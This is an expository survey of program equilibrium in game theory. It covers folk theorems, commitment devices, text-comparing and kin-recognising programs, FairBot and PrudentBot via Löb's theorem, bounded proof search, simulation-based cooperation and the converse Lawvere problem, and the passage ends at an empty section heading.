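By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a pair of payoffs can arise in a two-player program equilibrium if and only if some pair of independent mixed actions produces it and each player gets at least their minmax payoff. Since programs can randomise, the minmax payoff is an expected payoff, and the opponent may use a mixed action to enforce it.

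To support such a pair, both players submit this program:

```
if PROGRAM 1 = PROGRAM 2
   then play my part of the agreed pair of mixed actions
   else play the mixed action that holds the other player to the minmax payoff
```

The text lists both players' instructions, and the program selects its owner's. As with Peters and Szentes's contracts, a player who submits anything else is held to the minmax payoff, so switching doesn't help.

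No equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a mixed action that guarantees at least this payoff on average. A program that always plays this mixed action keeps the guarantee against every opponent, even one that reads it, because its text contains the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A player with a lower payoff could therefore gain by switching to this program.

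Matching pennies has no equilibrium when contracts can't randomise. With randomisation, two programs that each play heads and tails with equal probability form a program equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is 0, the minmax payoff.

With more than two players, Tennenholtz's program contains a separate punishment for each possible deviator. It compares every other player's text with its own, and if one differs, it carries out its owner's part of the punishment for that player.

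In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p and player 2's is 1 + 2p − q. Each player's minmax payoff is 1, so programs can support the pair (p, q) exactly when 2q ≥ p and 2p ≥ q. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so does having player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then expects 1, the same as under mutual defection, and player 2 expects 2.5. The theorem therefore shows that programs make cooperation possible, but not that players will choose it or share its benefits equally.

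### Payoffs that require a joint lottery

With the payoffs used here for the Prisoner's Dilemma, independent draws can produce every pair of expected payoffs that a lottery over the four outcomes can produce. This is not true of every game. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give this example:

| | fight | relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

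If the players tossed a coin to decide who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average. They get less if they randomise independently, because sometimes both fight, and sometimes both relinquish and get nothing. If each player fights with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), or 10p − 8p², which is at most 3⅛, at p = ⅝. Kalai and colleagues give the same maximum for a variant with two styles of fighting, although the players can reach about 3.14 there if both always fight in the same style.

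Kalai and colleagues replace programs with commitment devices. A device selects its owner's action in response to the opponent's device, as a lawyer might act differently depending on which lawyer the other side has hired. In their construction, each device has three parts:

- a proposed lottery over the outcomes of the base game,
- a number between 0 and 1,
- a fallback action.

If both devices propose the same lottery, the players add their numbers, and the fractional part of the sum selects the outcome. If the proposals differ, each player takes their fallback action.

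To get 5 each in the example, both players propose a lottery in which player 1 fights alone if the fraction is at most ½ and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If their numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fraction is 0.3, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. Each player picks their number at random, with all values equally likely. The fraction is then equally likely to take any value, whatever number the other player picks, so neither can influence the odds. Both choose fighting as the fallback action, so a player who proposes a different lottery gets at most 2.

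In this construction, a device can respond to the opponent's proposed lottery but not to the opponent's fallback action. This restriction matters when only a random punishment works, as in matching pennies. Kalai and colleagues' devices don't randomise, so the players must draw their fallback actions before they choose their devices. If the opponent's device could respond to the drawn action, it could play the best reply, and the opponent would escape the punishment.

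Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has one infinite set of these devices whose equilibria give every payoff pair that a lottery over outcomes can produce, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. If the base game has rational payoffs, a finite set can do the same only when these payoff pairs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. But a finite set is always enough if all the probabilities in the lotteries are multiples of 1/n for some fixed n.

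The devices also leave each player free not to commit. For every action there is a neutral device that always plays it, and the opponent's devices can't distinguish between neutral devices, so a player can choose an action privately, as in the base game. Programs don't offer this privacy, because "always cooperate" and "always defect" have different texts and an opponent's program can treat them differently. Declining to commit can still leave the player worse off, because the opponent's device can detect that the player hasn't accepted the proposed lottery. In the example above, it responds by fighting.

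Programs fall short of these payoffs only because Tennenholtz considers equilibria in which each player submits one particular program. He leaves random choices between programs to further study. If players may choose programs at random, each can write a random number into their program, and the programs can ignore these numbers when they check whether their texts match. They can then add the numbers and use the sum to carry out the same lottery, to whatever precision the computer allows.

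Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice. Peters and Szentes's objection to sets of contracts designed for a particular result also applies to these devices, because they list the outcomes of one base game. Text comparison has an advantage here, since a single language can serve every game.

### When the texts differ slightly

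Text comparison is fragile. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces are enough to make two otherwise identical programs count as different. Renaming a variable has the same effect. Suppose two people independently write the program "cooperate if the opponent's text equals mine, and otherwise defect". Their texts will almost certainly differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1, although both players intended to cooperate.

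The players must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand, which strangers who have never communicated cannot do. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a buyer and a seller can each sign any of the many contracts in an estate agent's office, and the sale goes ahead only if they sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine this happening without communication, but think it fairly likely if the buyer and seller can talk first. The players' agreement doesn't have to be binding, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed program can do no better than to submit it too.

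A careless edit can do even more damage. Suppose someone adds a space to the last line of the quine above but doesn't change the template in the first line. The edited program still reconstructs the original text and compares the opponent's text with that, so it cooperates with the original and defects against its own copies. The original defects against the edited program because their texts differ, so the original's owner gets 3 and the edited program's owner gets 0.

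Nakayama calls a program self-sacrificing if it defects against its own copy but cooperates with some other program. He shows that every self-recognising program has self-sacrificing counterparts, because any other program that computes the same function is self-sacrificing. The self-recognising program defects against these counterparts while they cooperate with it.

### Why programs can't test for equal behaviour

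No general test can tell a program whether its opponent computes the same function, however that opponent is written, so programs cannot rely on such a test to decide when to cooperate. Levine and Szentes (2006) show in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* that the equivalence of two Turing machines is undecidable, and they explain why this matters for theories of repeated play and evolution. By the earlier argument about always-halting programs, equivalence remains undecidable even if every program halts.

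Nakayama derives the same limit from Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, if some computable functions have a property and others do not, no machine can determine for every program, from its text, whether the function it computes has the property. "Being the function that this program computes" is such a property.

If two programs always halt but give different answers on some text, running both on one text after another will eventually find a case. If they agree on every text, the search never ends, because there are infinitely many texts to check. A mathematical proof can show that they agree in only some of these cases.

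Cooperation doesn't require equal behaviour either. Wärneryd points out that a conditional cooperator needs information about what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator, but doesn't have to recognise identical copies. For example, two programs could respond differently to "always cooperate" and still cooperate with each other.

### Programs that recognise their relatives

Nakayama loosens text comparison without testing whether programs behave the same way. He fixes a finite list of filler instructions that have no effect, and counts two programs as kin if their texts are identical once all the filler at the end is removed. If the list has m filler instructions, there are mⁿ ways to add n of them to the end of a program, and n can be any number, so every program has infinitely many kin. A machine can always check kinship because it only has to compare finite texts.

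A kinship-recognising program cooperates with its relatives and defects against every other program. This definition refers to the program itself, but Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since filler has no effect, all its relatives compute the same function, and any two of them cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives each player 2. A player who switches to another relative still gets 2, and one who switches to a program outside the family gets at most 1. Any two relatives therefore form an equilibrium, and the players no longer need to agree on the exact text.

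The equilibrium is stable because any program that counts as kin behaves the same way. A looser test could let in defectors. If the test compared only first lines, anyone could copy the first line and add an instruction to defect. A useful test must be computable and accept only programs that cooperate in return. Within these limits, one could extend Nakayama's method to programs that differ only in spacing or variable names by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them.

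However, no such test recognises every program with the same behaviour, because program equivalence is undecidable. In Nakayama's version, putting an idle instruction at the beginning of the program instead of the end puts it outside the family. The result is another self-sacrificing program, which cooperates with the whole family while the family defects against it.

Two kinship-recognising programs from different families also fail to cooperate. They would do better if each could recognise that the other is of the same type, but Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this too. Nakayama shows that the task is harder than the halting problem. If a machine halts, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no procedure, however long it runs, can list all the kinship-recognising programs or all the programs that are not kinship-recognising.

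### Conditions on actions instead of texts

van der Hoek and colleagues let strategies refer directly to what the players do. Their approach uses model checking, an automatic method for verifying that a system, typically one with finitely many states, satisfies a statement about its behaviour over time. A strategy is a finite tree of possible actions, with a condition at every branch. The conditions can refer to the past, present or future actions of any player, including the strategy's owner.

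In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each strategy has one condition. The player cooperates if it is true and defects if it is false. An outcome is coherent if every player's action agrees with their condition. As with the fixed points in Bastianello and Ismail's games, there may be none, exactly one or several:

| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
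|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| (always) | player 1 cooperates | mutual cooperation |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

The wording of a condition no longer matters. If player 2 writes "it is not the case that player 1 fails to cooperate" instead of "player 1 cooperates", the coherent outcomes stay the same. Two people can therefore submit compatible strategies without having agreed on a text.

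But when both players cooperate only if the other does, mutual defection is coherent too. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, and van der Hoek and colleagues don't offer it as a theory of rational choice. Defining a program equilibrium also requires a rule like Bastianello and Ismail's for cases with several coherent outcomes or none. Text comparison doesn't need such a rule because it gives one action for every pair of texts.

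van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, either directly or through a chain of other decisions. This covers strategies that respond only to the past. Suppose, for example, that two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and each copies the other's previous move, but player 1 starts by cooperating and player 2 by defecting. The only coherent outcome is that they take turns cooperating.

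The theorem doesn't help with cooperation in a single round. If player 1's action doesn't depend on player 2's, player 2 gains by defecting, and the same holds with the players swapped. A cooperative equilibrium therefore requires each action to depend on the other, and the theorem excludes this circular dependence.

With many players, coherent outcomes can also be hard to find. Checking a proposed outcome is quick, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each variable has a player who chooses whether it is true or false, and one further player has a consistent action only if these choices make the formula true. A coherent outcome therefore exists if and only if the formula can be true, and no known method decides this quickly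 for all formulas.

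## Programs that predict each other by proof or by simulation

A program that compares texts rejects every opponent whose text differs from its own, even one that would have cooperated. It could avoid this by finding out what the opponent will do. The obvious method, as with the copying machine in matching pennies, is to run the opponent on the program's own text and copy the result. But when two such programs meet, each runs the other without end. The two known ways to avoid this regress are to search for a proof of what the opponent will do instead of running it, or to run the opponent but sometimes act without running it.

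### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. PA is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and it can describe programs by encoding them as numbers.

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. A player facing FairBot therefore gets at most 1 by defecting and at most 2 by cooperating, so two FairBots are in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

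It isn't obvious that they do, since each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they did for two players who use "match". A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Let Prov(P) be the statement of arithmetic that PA proves P. Löb's theorem says:

If PA proves "Prov(P) → P", then PA proves P.

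The formula "Prov(P) → P" means that P is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this formula only when it can prove P itself.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Mutual cooperation follows in four steps:

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves Prov(B) → A and Prov(A) → B.
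2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part, so PA proves that Prov(A and B) implies both Prov(A) and Prov(B).
3. Together, these give a proof in PA of Prov(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The proofs that the two FairBots look for therefore exist, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

The proof of Löb's theorem explains how the regress disappears. It uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves Ψ, then P", which exists for the same reason that a contract can describe its own code number. Suppose that PA proves Ψ. Then PA proves "if PA proves Ψ, then P". It also proves that it proves Ψ, because it can check the proof, and so it proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives a proof of Prov(Ψ) → Prov(P). Combined with the assumption that PA proves Prov(P) → P, this yields a proof of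 Prov(Ψ) → P. That statement is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ. PA can check this proof too, so it proves Prov(Ψ), and therefore P.

Because the argument uses only what a FairBot does when a proof exists, two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They don't need the same axioms, as long as both systems include PA. They would still cooperate if one added the axiom that PA is consistent and the other added the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second axiom is still a bad choice because it is false, and a false axiom can lead a FairBot to cooperate with a defector.

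Strictly speaking, FairBot isn't a program, because no machine can always determine that a proof doesn't exist. Barasz and colleagues therefore define their players as formulas of arithmetic, as Peters and Szentes do with their contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes FairBot a definable contract.

### Modal agents and why their actions are determined

FairBot belongs to a larger class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's actions against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. In symbols, X is a modal agent if it cooperates with Z exactly when

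φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), ..., Z(Yₙ))

is true. Here Z(X) stands for "Z cooperates with X", and Y₁ to Yₙ are the simpler agents. The formula φ combines these statements using "and", "or", "not" and Prov, and each statement must stand inside a Prov. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" are modal agents whose formulas ignore the opponent.

The requirement about Prov guarantees that any two modal agents have exactly one outcome. Without it, a pair could have no consistent outcome, or more than one, as in Bastianello and Ismail's games. In provability logic, an equation in which the unknown statement appears only inside Prov has a solution, and PA proves all its solutions equivalent.

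One can find the solution by working in stages, numbered from 0. At each stage, Prov(P) counts as true if P was true at every earlier stage. No stage comes before stage 0, so every Prov(P) counts as true there. Each action then depends only on earlier stages, not on itself. The actions of two modal agents eventually stop changing, and the agents actually take these final actions.

Here is the calculation for FairBot and for a contrarian program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

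| Program | Opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | always defect | c | d | d | d |
| FairBot | FairBot | c | c | c | c |
| FairBot | contrarian | c | d | d | d |
| contrarian | FairBot | d | d | c | c |

FairBot and the contrarian correspond to "match" and "oppose", but they have a definite outcome, in which the contrarian cooperates and FairBot defects. Logicians call this method Kripke semantics. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that uses it to check the results.

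Modal agents also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot defects against a rewritten copy of itself, so it is not a modal agent.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with "always cooperate" and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

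- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against "always defect".

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against "always cooperate".

The second test needs the stronger system because proving that FairBot defects against "always defect" requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. FairBot defects because there is no proof in PA that "always defect" cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so FairBot would cooperate if PA were inconsistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against its own copies.

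The test against a third program is also essential. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, just as it proves that "always cooperate" does. The agent's formula has the same inputs in both cases, so the agent must cooperate with both programs.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting an unconditional cooperator, which some readers may consider a fault, with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate into a more dangerous form but doesn't, so one can describe it as cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends.

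No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because an opponent can always single out one text for punishment. The problem remains among modal agents, even though they can't respond to texts. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with "always defect", so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against "always defect".

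Timing can also prevent mutual cooperation. A slow version of FairBot can defect at the early stages of the calculation and start responding to its opponent only afterwards. Because of the defection at stage 0, the ordinary FairBot defects at every later stage. Every modal agent that defects against "always defect" likewise fails to reach mutual cooperation with any sufficiently slow version.

### Proofs of limited length

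A real program has to stop searching at some point. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that search only for proofs of at most k characters. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Both always halt, even against an opponent that runs forever, so any finite collection of them is mutually halting.

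The limit on proof length can change the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with "always defect", because ten characters are too few to prove that the opponent defects. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks what the copies would do, and about 95% predicted defection. A plausible but mistaken argument for defection is that one copy must prove that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and this endless chain can't fit into k characters. The copies don't need the chain, because the self-referring sentence Ψ takes its place.

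The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019. Let Provₖ(P) mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the proof system proves that Provₖ(p(k)) → p(k) for all k above some threshold, then it also proves p(k) for all k above a possibly higher threshold.

For DupocBot, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. The theorem's assumption holds by definition, because DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k). The theorem gives one proof that covers all large k. Applying that proof to a particular k mainly requires writing down k, which takes about log k characters, so for large k the proof fits within the limit.

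The same argument with the actions exchanged shows that two copies of CupodBot defect when k is large. CupodBot's owner therefore gets 1 against a copy, while DupocBot's owner gets 2, even though CupodBot seems friendlier because it never defects against a cooperator and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The outcome between copies depends on which action a proof triggers, because the prediction of that action is self-fulfilling.

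CIMCIC cooperates under a weaker condition than DupocBot. It only has to prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. For large k, the limited version of Löb's theorem implies that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, and that CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, which gives DupocBot's owner 3 and CupodBot's owner 0. Symmetry suggests this answer, because the programs are identical except that c and d are exchanged, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But exchanging c and d in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. A statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection, and this difference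 could decide the outcome when the proof searches are limited.

Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. They add two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof produces another valid proof with the same number of symbols. A search for a statement therefore succeeds within a given limit if and only if the search for the exchanged statement does.

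Swapping cooperation and defection in both programs therefore swaps them in the outcome. The swap also turns DupocBot against CupodBot into CupodBot against DupocBot, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because the proof system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k, as conjectured.

In this match, CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, and DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Both statements are true, but both searches fail because every proof of either statement is longer than k. The result also depends on the proof system. Exchanging the actions may change the length of a proof in a system that fixes which action is 0, so the argument doesn't settle the conjecture for proof systems in general.

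### What Lean checked

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their theory in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Because the kernel checks the proofs, an agent's error can't make a false proof pass. Readers still have to trust the kernel and the library of logic the work uses. They also have to judge whether ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, express the intended ideas.

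More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves a single bound on how many symbols the proof system needs to verify its own proofs. The limited version of Löb's theorem requires that this number not grow too fast. Critch and colleagues assumed that it grows in proportion to the length of the proof being verified. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the theorem.

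They also found an error in the earlier paper. DIMCID is a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues claimed that it cooperates with "always cooperate". But an implication with a false condition is true, so a proof that DIMCID defects easily extends to a proof of the implication, which makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, for large k it defects against every opponent. This also settles another of Critch and colleagues' open problems, by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other.

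### Outcomes that depend on open questions about proof length

Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. The Lean proofs establish the outcome of 69 of these pairs for large k. In each of the other nine, the outcome depends on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search fails.

Some true statements about what a program does have no proof within the program's search limit. For example, a program might search, up to a limit, for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. So it finds none and defects. The statement is therefore true, but no proof of it fits within the limit.

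It is an open question whether DupocBot cooperates with a variant of CupodBot that Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is that of CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails. Otherwise DupocBot defects and its owner gets 3.

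The question is closely related to how many symbols a proof system needs to prove its own consistency up to a given proof length. For each n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction by checking them all. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough, but they would be if DupocBot could find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot.

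PrudentBot has the same difficulty when the length of its proofs is limited. It must prove that its opponent defects against "always defect". An opponent that relies on proofs defects there because its search fails, so PrudentBot must prove that this search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot uses PA+1 to do so. A limited program can only search through longer proofs, but the version that Duclaux and colleagues study has the same limit k for both of its tests. It is therefore an open question whether this version cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot. In these matches, both programs cooperate if the required proofs fit within k symbols, and both defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their tables that the proofs do not fit, but they present this as a convention and repeat their analysis under the opposite assumption.

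### Simulation that always comes to an end

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress without using proofs. His program makes a random choice before it looks at its opponent:

```
with probability e: play c
otherwise: run OPPONENT on my text and play the result
```

When two copies meet, one runs the other, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends at each step with probability e, so the probability that it continues beyond n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. A chain has 1/e runs on average, or ten if e = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies this action, so both players are certain to cooperate.

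To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player switches to "always defect". The other player's program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection. The defector earns

3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e

on average. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if e is below ½. At exactly ½ switching makes no difference, and above ½ it pays.

Randomising doesn't help the deviator either. If the new program cooperates with probability q, the opponent cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the deviator's expected payoff is 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)q. When e is below ½, this payoff rises with q to a maximum of 2 at q = 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of ⅔ instead of ½ because he uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector. A positive e in one of the two programs is enough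 to end the chain.

When e is small, a defector gains little, but the chains are longer. With e = 0.01, a defector earns 1.02, and a chain between two copies takes 100 runs on average.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, the simulated opponent's move takes the place of the previous move. He turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot game in the same way.

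### Longer histories and shared randomness

The original method may never finish when there are more than two players. In a three-player game, a program that runs both opponents with probability 1 − e starts 2(1 − e) new runs on average. If e is below ½, that average is more than one, so the number of runs can grow without end.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this problem by having each program first draw at random which round of an imagined repeated game it is in. With probability e, it is in the first round and acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round and responds to the whole history. It controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so they place themselves in earlier rounds and cannot detect that they are being simulated. Each level of simulation therefore starts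 closer to the first round, and the process ends.

Many of these simulations repeat each other. If at least two programs have e below ½ and the programs don't store results, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. If they store and reuse results, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/e, provided that the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

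The results depend on whether the programs can read a common sequence of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they can, simulation can sustain all payoffs that a joint lottery over outcomes can produce, as long as each player gets more than their minmax payoff. This folk theorem holds for any number of players. In Kalai and colleagues' game of fighting and relinquishing, for example, the common sequence can decide who relinquishes. A program might use private random numbers to hide a deviation, but the simulations detect when it reads them, and the others can punish it for doing so.

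### What simulation can't sustain without shared randomness

Without a common sequence, a player can defect at random in a way that some opponents notice and others miss. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Otherwise, if anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing.

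Suppose that pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, using a random number that stays the same throughout each program's simulations. Pirates 2 and 3 run separate simulations with their own random numbers, so each detects the defection with probability at most ¾, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then gets at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75.

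If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Both amounts exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Programs that compare texts can sustain full cooperation, because both opponents would certainly notice a changed text and hire lawyers.

The limit applies to more than one design. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their opponents' texts only to run them, and only on programs of the same kind. They require that no player can stop the others from halting merely by changing an action, which excludes programs that punish by running forever. Each program has a random depth of simulation. A player can choose to deviate only when its depth is large, and opponents notice only if their own simulations go deeper still. No choice of depths makes full cooperation stable for the pirates. Simulation without shared randomness therefore can't achieve every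 outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and exactly which outcomes it can achieve is an open question.

The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. Simulation can then sustain any payoffs that independent draws can produce, provided every player gets more than the minmax payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, because a player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the opponent cooperates.

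Sometimes a less symmetric pair of programs does better. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending the money doubles it, and player 2 can then keep all 6 dollars or return 4. If player 2 submits "always return 4", player 1 can run this program twice and send the money only if it returns 4 both times.

Two test runs are necessary because with only one, player 2 can gain by switching to a program that returns 4 with probability f. Player 2's expected payoff is then f(6 − 4f), which is 2.25 at f = ¾, more than the honest payoff of 2. With two runs, the expected payoff is f²(6 − 4f), which never exceeds 2. The standard programs of Cooper and colleagues can't sustain this trade, because a player 2 who occasionally keeps the money gains 4 each time and loses only 2 from the punishment.

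### Proof and simulation compared

Players who choose different methods can still cooperate, as Oesterheld shows for FairBot and his own simulating program. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. CIMCIC also cooperates with the simulating program. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program cooperates with "always defect" with probability e. If PrudentBot only requires the simulating program to defect against "always defect" with probability at least 1 − e, or any lower threshold, it cooperates too.

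Rewriting a program without changing its behavior doesn't affect simulation, but it can affect a limited proof search, because a convoluted program may need a longer proof. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because DupocBot rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Cooper and colleagues see it as a practical obstacle, since proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, while running the network is straightforward.

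Proof search is also slow, because going through all possible texts takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems hold whatever the order of the search, so a program could try a known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost immediately. But such a proof depends on the details of both programs, and the researchers acknowledge a trade-off between speed and the variety of opponents a program can handle.

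Limited proof search gives protection that simulation lacks. DupocBot always finishes and chooses a move, and it never cooperates with a defector. Oesterheld's program, which uses simulation, cooperates with a defector with probability e, and an opponent that runs forever can make it run forever too.

Simulation has been extended further beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma than proof has. Barasz and colleagues point out that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems. If several outcomes are better for both players than no agreement, the programs still need a way to choose which one to try to prove.

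## Rules that answer with probabilities

Oesterheld's program uses randomness to end a chain of simulations. Randomness can also block the diagonal argument if each rule answers with a probability of cooperating that varies continuously with the opponent. The argument then fails because every continuous map α from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The difference α(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in [0,1].

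Whether a complete set of continuous rules exists is a separate question, and it has turned out to be difficult.

### The converse Lawvere problem

Continuity requires a notion of which rules are close to each other. Mathematicians express this by treating the rules as the points of a topological space X, a set together with a choice of which subsets are open. Let [0,1]^X be the space of all continuous functions from X to [0,1]. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, asked whether any space X has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X. A surjection reaches every element of its target, so every continuous way of responding to the members of X would be the behaviour of some member of X.

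*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) calls this the converse Lawvere problem. Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from a surjection, whereas here we have the fixed points and want the surjection.

The surjection must be continuous so that rules can respond to each other's behaviour. If a tiny change in a rule t could abruptly change what t does, then "cooperate with the same probability as t does against me" would not be a continuous response to t, so it would not be in the set.

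No solution exists if the points of X are all isolated from each other, because every function on X is then continuous and the original proof of impossibility applies. Lawvere's theorem also rules out the surjection if the answers lie on a circle instead of an interval, because rotating a circle by a quarter turn leaves no point fixed. A solution must therefore use some property of the interval that the circle lacks.

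### Spaces that cannot work

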